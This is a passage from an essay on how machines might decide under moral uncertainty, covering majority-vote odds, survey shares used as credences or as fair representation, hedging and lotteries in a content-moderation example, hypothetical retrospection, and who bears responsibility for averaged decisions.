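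odds = (q / (1 − q))^(a − b)

The largest Dutch class has about 65 per cent of the 99 respondents, so suppose 64 people favour one view and 35 the other. If each person is right 55 per cent of the time, the odds that the majority is right are (0.55/0.45)^29, or about 337 to 1. We should then be 99.7 per cent confident in the majority's view, rather than 65 per cent.

The formula depends on the difference in size between the two groups, not on the majority's share of the votes. A vote of 1,029 to 1,000 supports the same 99.7 per cent credence, although the majority has less than 51 per cent of the votes. If people are right only half the time, our credence stays at 50 per cent however they vote.

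Real respondents are unlikely to be fully independent. If we gave their answers only an eleventh of the weight of independent ones, the odds would be about 1.7 to 1 and our credence would be 63 per cent, which is close to the class share only by coincidence.

An official who thinks everyone's opinion deserves equal weight could adopt the average of respondents' credences in a view. If every respondent is certain, this average equals the share who favour the view, so the share can be used directly as a credence. But people are often unsure. Suppose 65 out of 100 people have a credence of 0.6 in the first view and the other 35 have a credence of 0.1. Then 65 per cent favour it, but the average credence is only 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.1, or about 0.43. The Dutch survey didn't measure how confident people were, so it can't be used to calculate this average.

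If respondents' answers are not evidence of what is right, neither is the number of people who give each answer. The share of respondents in a class then only describes the population, and anyone who wants to use it as a weight needs another reason for doing so.

### Shares as fair representation

The better reason is that people should influence decisions that affect them. A party with 30 per cent of the votes may deserve 30 per cent of the seats in parliament, but not because its programme has a 30 per cent chance of being correct. Szabo and Modgil come close to this position when they use credences to represent the proportion of people who support each theory.

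This defence is more convincing, but it turns the problem into one of social choice, which has different standards of success. If a philosopher finds a fatal flaw in the case for a view, our credence in the view should fall at once, but its supporters keep their claim to representation until they change their minds. If their number grows because they have more children, their claim grows too, but the view becomes no more likely to be true. Leaving cyclists out of a survey is a problem for fair representation in any case, but it is a problem for evidence only if cyclists know or notice things that drivers don't.

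Strategic answers also matter more when a machine represents people rather than moral theories. Zanetti notes that voting rules for moral theories inherit a concern about strategic voting, which hardly makes sense there because theories have no interest in winning. People do have that interest, so a machine that represents them has to resist exaggeration. It also should not give a group extra influence for answering more consistently, which is what happens when the Dutch classes are averaged.

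Prejudiced views are the hardest case. A designer who assigns credences to moral views can give a racist view almost no credence, but a designer who represents people in proportion to their numbers would have to give that view influence in proportion to its support, unless a prior rule about rights excludes it. Democracies often put such rules in a constitution, and a machine would need something similar.

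Moral realists think some moral views are true whatever anyone believes. They would read a share of 65 per cent as a description of the respondents, and as evidence about the truth only to the extent that the respondents are reliable. Relativists think moral claims are true only relative to some person's or society's standards, so on their view there is no single truth for the machine to be uncertain about. They can read the 65 per cent as a measure of how common a standard is.

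Expressivists hold that moral statements express attitudes such as disapproval. This makes credence hard for them to explain, because someone can disapprove of a policy mildly but be sure it is wrong, or strongly but be unsure. MacAskill and colleagues base a chapter on two papers about this problem by Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson. Other anti-realists think the right policy is whatever people would accept after informed reflection. They could treat today's share as a forecast of where reflection would lead, though a poor one if people change their answers from week to week. All of them could accept the argument from representation, because it doesn't depend on whether moral views can be true.

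### What to do with a contested photograph

Despite its title, *Computer Says I Don't Know* describes a machine that always returns a ranking. We can compare the alternatives using the earlier example of a moderation program that has to judge the famous war photograph of a naked child. On the "publish" view, the photograph is vital news, while on the "protect" view, showing it wrongs the child. The scores below are invented and assume a common scale.

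| | Publish view (0.6) | Protect view (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it up | 0 | −10 | −4 |
| Put it behind a warning | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Remove it | −10 | 0 | −6 |

**Acting on the best average** means using the warning, which is also a hedge because it avoids a serious wrong on either view. But averaging and hedging can lead to different choices. If the warning scored −5 on both views, leaving the photograph up would have the best average, but a cautious designer might still choose the warning because its worst score would be −5, compared with −10 for leaving the photograph up.

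**Randomising in proportion to shares** would leave the photograph up with probability 0.6 and remove it otherwise. This averages −4.8, and no lottery can average better than the best single option. If 0.6 is a credence, the lottery acts on the correct view only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60 per cent for always following the more likely view. If 0.6 is the share of users who hold the publish view, the lottery looks more reasonable, because over many cases each group gets its way in proportion to its size. But two photographers with nearly identical pictures could get opposite decisions, and neither could learn why. Lotteries seem fairer when people have equal claims to something indivisible, such as a kidney.

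**Choosing the reversible option** could mean hiding the photograph for a few hours, since the network can restore it later but cannot make people forget it. Van de Poel argues that moral uncertainty gives us reason to seek adjustable decisions, among other things. But these decisions are not neutral. News loses value with delay, so even a temporary removal partly does what the protect view requires. In road policy, a government can reverse a tax after a year, but any deaths in the meantime are permanent.

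**Asking a person** is worthwhile if the answer improves the decision by more than is lost in getting it. Suppose that 0.6 and 0.4 are credences, and that a review panel identifies the correct view 80 per cent of the time. If the program follows the panel, it makes a mistake worth −10 in 20 per cent of cases, for an average of −2. The warning averages −3, so the panel's answer is worth 1 unit. Suppose also that the program hides the photograph while it waits, and that each hour loses 0.25 units in staff time and news value. A two-hour wait brings the average to −2.5, so the program should ask, but an eight-hour wait brings it to −4, so the program should show the warning immediately. The break-even point is four hours. If the panel were right only 70 per cent of the time, following it would be no better than the warning even if it answered instantly.

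This calculation fails if 0.6 and 0.4 are shares of users who are all certain of their views. The panel can't raise the average by finding out which users are "correct". It may still have the authority to decide, or it may think of a compromise that suits both groups better, but those benefits need a separate argument.

**Gathering more judgments** mainly reduces statistical error. With these scores, the warning has the best average when the publish view's share is between 30 and 70 per cent. If a survey of 99 people puts the share at 60 per cent, the standard error is about 5 points, so the true share is probably below 70 and a larger survey would be unlikely to change the decision. If the estimate were 68 per cent, a larger survey might change the decision, but the improvement would be small. Even at a true share of 72 per cent, leaving the photograph up would average −2.8, against −3 for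 the warning. More judgments are more useful when they give the designer new information, such as how the child in the photograph, now grown up, feels about it.

A designer may also be unsure which of these strategies to follow. Corrêa and de Oliveira describe the resulting regress, in which uncertainty about moral theories calls for a rule, uncertainty about that rule calls for another, and so on. They reply that a decision-maker needs to continue only until she can decide. If she reaches the limit of her ability without an answer, further rules can't help her. At that point, a machine would do well to stop and hand the decision to a person, if there is time.

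### Objections to moral hedging

In 2015, the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen argued against moral hedging on the grounds that it relies on meaningless comparisons of value between theories. The warning comes out best in the table only because a serious wrong counts as 10 on both views, and neither view implies that the two 10s are equal. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that there may be a universal scale of choiceworthiness. Van de Poel answers that even if this scale exists, we can't tell from that which numbers to write in the table.

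However, hedging does not always need exact numbers. The warning still has the best average if we multiply the protect view's scores by any factor between about 0.65 and 3.5, so a designer only has to believe that the stakes on the two views are roughly similar. Zanetti proposes that people who distrust any single way of comparing theories try several and choose an option that does well enough on all of them. This protects against a wrong scale but does not help someone who thinks that even rough comparisons are meaningless.

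A second objection is that hedging reflects the wrong motive. Philosophers such as Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson argue that a good person helps a child because the child is suffering, while someone who hedges seems to care about "doing whatever is right" in the abstract, which they call a moral fetish. Van de Poel replies that this may be an acceptable drawback, and that there are other ways to take moral uncertainty seriously. The objection is weaker against a machine than against a person, because a machine presumably has no motives of this kind.

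Others hold that we should ignore moral uncertainty when deciding what to do. They argue that moral ignorance, unlike factual ignorance, is no excuse, because anyone can in principle work out what is right. But as van de Poel says, a serious person may be unable to work this out in practice, and she still has to act.

Van de Poel adds his own objection, which applies directly to public decisions. He imagines a government choosing between no lockdown, a partial lockdown and a full lockdown during a pandemic. It has a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism, 0.5 in a view that gives priority to the vulnerable, and 0.2 in a libertarian view. With his illustrative scores, the weighted averages are 26, 26 and 31, so the government orders a full lockdown. When citizens ask why, it can only point to the calculation. Van de Poel thinks they deserve the moral reasons for the decision and an explanation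 of why those reasons outweigh the others.

He considers two replies. The first is that a procedure can justify its result, as an election does. He answers that elections have democratic authority, while this procedure uses only one decision-maker's credences. The second is that averaging makes the right decision more likely. He doubts this, and doubts that any gain would be worth losing the ability to give reasons.

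His objection seems too strong. In his own example, the view that favours the vulnerable contributes 25 of the full lockdown's 31 points, so the government could truthfully say that protecting vulnerable people was its main reason. The warning on the photograph is even easier to defend, because it keeps the news available and spares the child some exposure. But the government cannot easily defend the credence of 0.5. That number describes how sure the government is, and a shop owner who has to close can reasonably ask why the government's confidence should count as a reason for her.

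### Defending a decision after the fact

Hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, does not use the average. The decision-maker imagines each way an action could turn out and asks whether she could still defend the action, given what she knew when she acted. In Hansson's example, someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If she tosses the coin and loses, she can still say that an even chance of the holiday was worth more than an apple. If she takes the apple, she has no good defence for giving up that chance, so she should toss the coin.

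*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a program. The program records an objection to an outcome if the outcome breaks a principle that an alternative would have respected and the action made the breach more likely. It then picks the action most likely to lead to an outcome with no objections.

Kolker and colleagues' test case is a university library system. A student logs on the night before an exam, and the system's records show that all the other students borrowed the same book. Recommending it would raise the student's chance of passing from 30 to 54 per cent but would use the others' data without their consent. When passing is the only thing that matters, the program recommends the book. Kolker and colleagues then add a rule against misusing data. Recommending the book always breaks this rule, so it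 scores 0. Saying nothing is open to objection only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so it scores 0.3 and the program chooses it.

That score is the student's chance of passing without help. If the chance were 1 per cent, saying nothing would still score higher, by 0.01 to 0, although the student would need the book far more. The program also doesn't account for how confident anyone is in either principle. In cases like this one, if an action is certain to break a rule, that rule will outweigh almost any benefit. Kolker and colleagues admit that mixing incompatible theories can produce a "worst of both worlds" result.

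The method produces arguments that people can read and dispute. Hansson designed it for uncertainty about facts, and van de Poel suggests extending it to moral uncertainty by judging each possible outcome by several moral theories and avoiding any outcome that is unacceptable under a credible theory. As he recognises, this may rule out every option or leave several. Someone also has to decide which theories are credible, and a strict theory could rule out almost any policy. He presents the method as part of a wider process of deliberation, in which people weigh the reasons that different theories offer instead of trying to settle which single theory is correct.

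### Leaving hard choices to institutions

If two options are on a par, neither more data nor a better formula will show which to choose. Chang argues that people can create a reason to choose one option by committing to it, as someone does when deciding to be a musician. Dobbe and colleagues apply this to communities and conclude that developers should not settle such choices alone, but have a duty to find where values conflict and give the people affected a way to influence the result.

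Their example is Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with a database of arrest photographs. The ACLU reported false matches, 40 per cent of them involving people of colour, and concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low for such a sensitive task. Both wanted to protect people, but Amazon was thinking of customers who use the product as agreed, while the ACLU was thinking of anyone the police might misidentify. They could not have settled whose standard should apply by measuring the error rate more accurately.

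Dobbe and colleagues want channels for dissent at every stage. During design, people should be able to dispute what the system models, and if they cannot agree, not building it should remain an option. After deployment, users need to be able to leave ("exit") and to demand changes ("voice"). A later paper, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), asks developers to recognise when a question has no determinate answer and to accept that technical methods can do little to resolve it.

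Institutions are slow, however, and they also have to combine conflicting views, so a parliament faces the same problems of voting and averaging. Not building a system is also a choice that helps some people and harms others. The advantage of institutions is that people can question them, appeal against their decisions and replace those in charge. This makes them better suited to general policies than to split-second choices. A legislature can decide in advance whether cars may take age into account, as Germany's did, so that the car does not need to consult anyone.

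### Who answers for an average

Suppose a transport ministry lets a machine choose road policies using the Dutch weights, and the machine picks one that saves time but leads to two more deaths a year. The 99 commuters can't be held responsible for this decision. They did not know their answers would guide a government, and many of them may oppose the result.

The official who approves the machine's choice is easier to blame. Dobbe and colleagues mention the "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controls, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Referring the photograph to a person, which looked like the responsible option, can create this role. A moderator who has ten seconds per picture and sees only the program's recommendation is not really deciding. To decide, she needs enough time, the verdicts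 of the separate groups, and the authority to overrule the program.

The designers should answer for their own decisions, including whom they surveyed, how many classes they kept and how they combined those classes. They should also report how close the result was and whether another reasonable method would have reversed it. But they should not have to answer for the decision to govern with the machine, which they did not make.

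That was the ministry's decision, so the ministry has to justify the policy. It cannot just tell the families of the dead what share of commuters belonged to each class. If it believes the time saved justifies the additional risk, it should say so and defend that judgment as its own. If it does not believe this, the average gives it no reason to adopt the policy.
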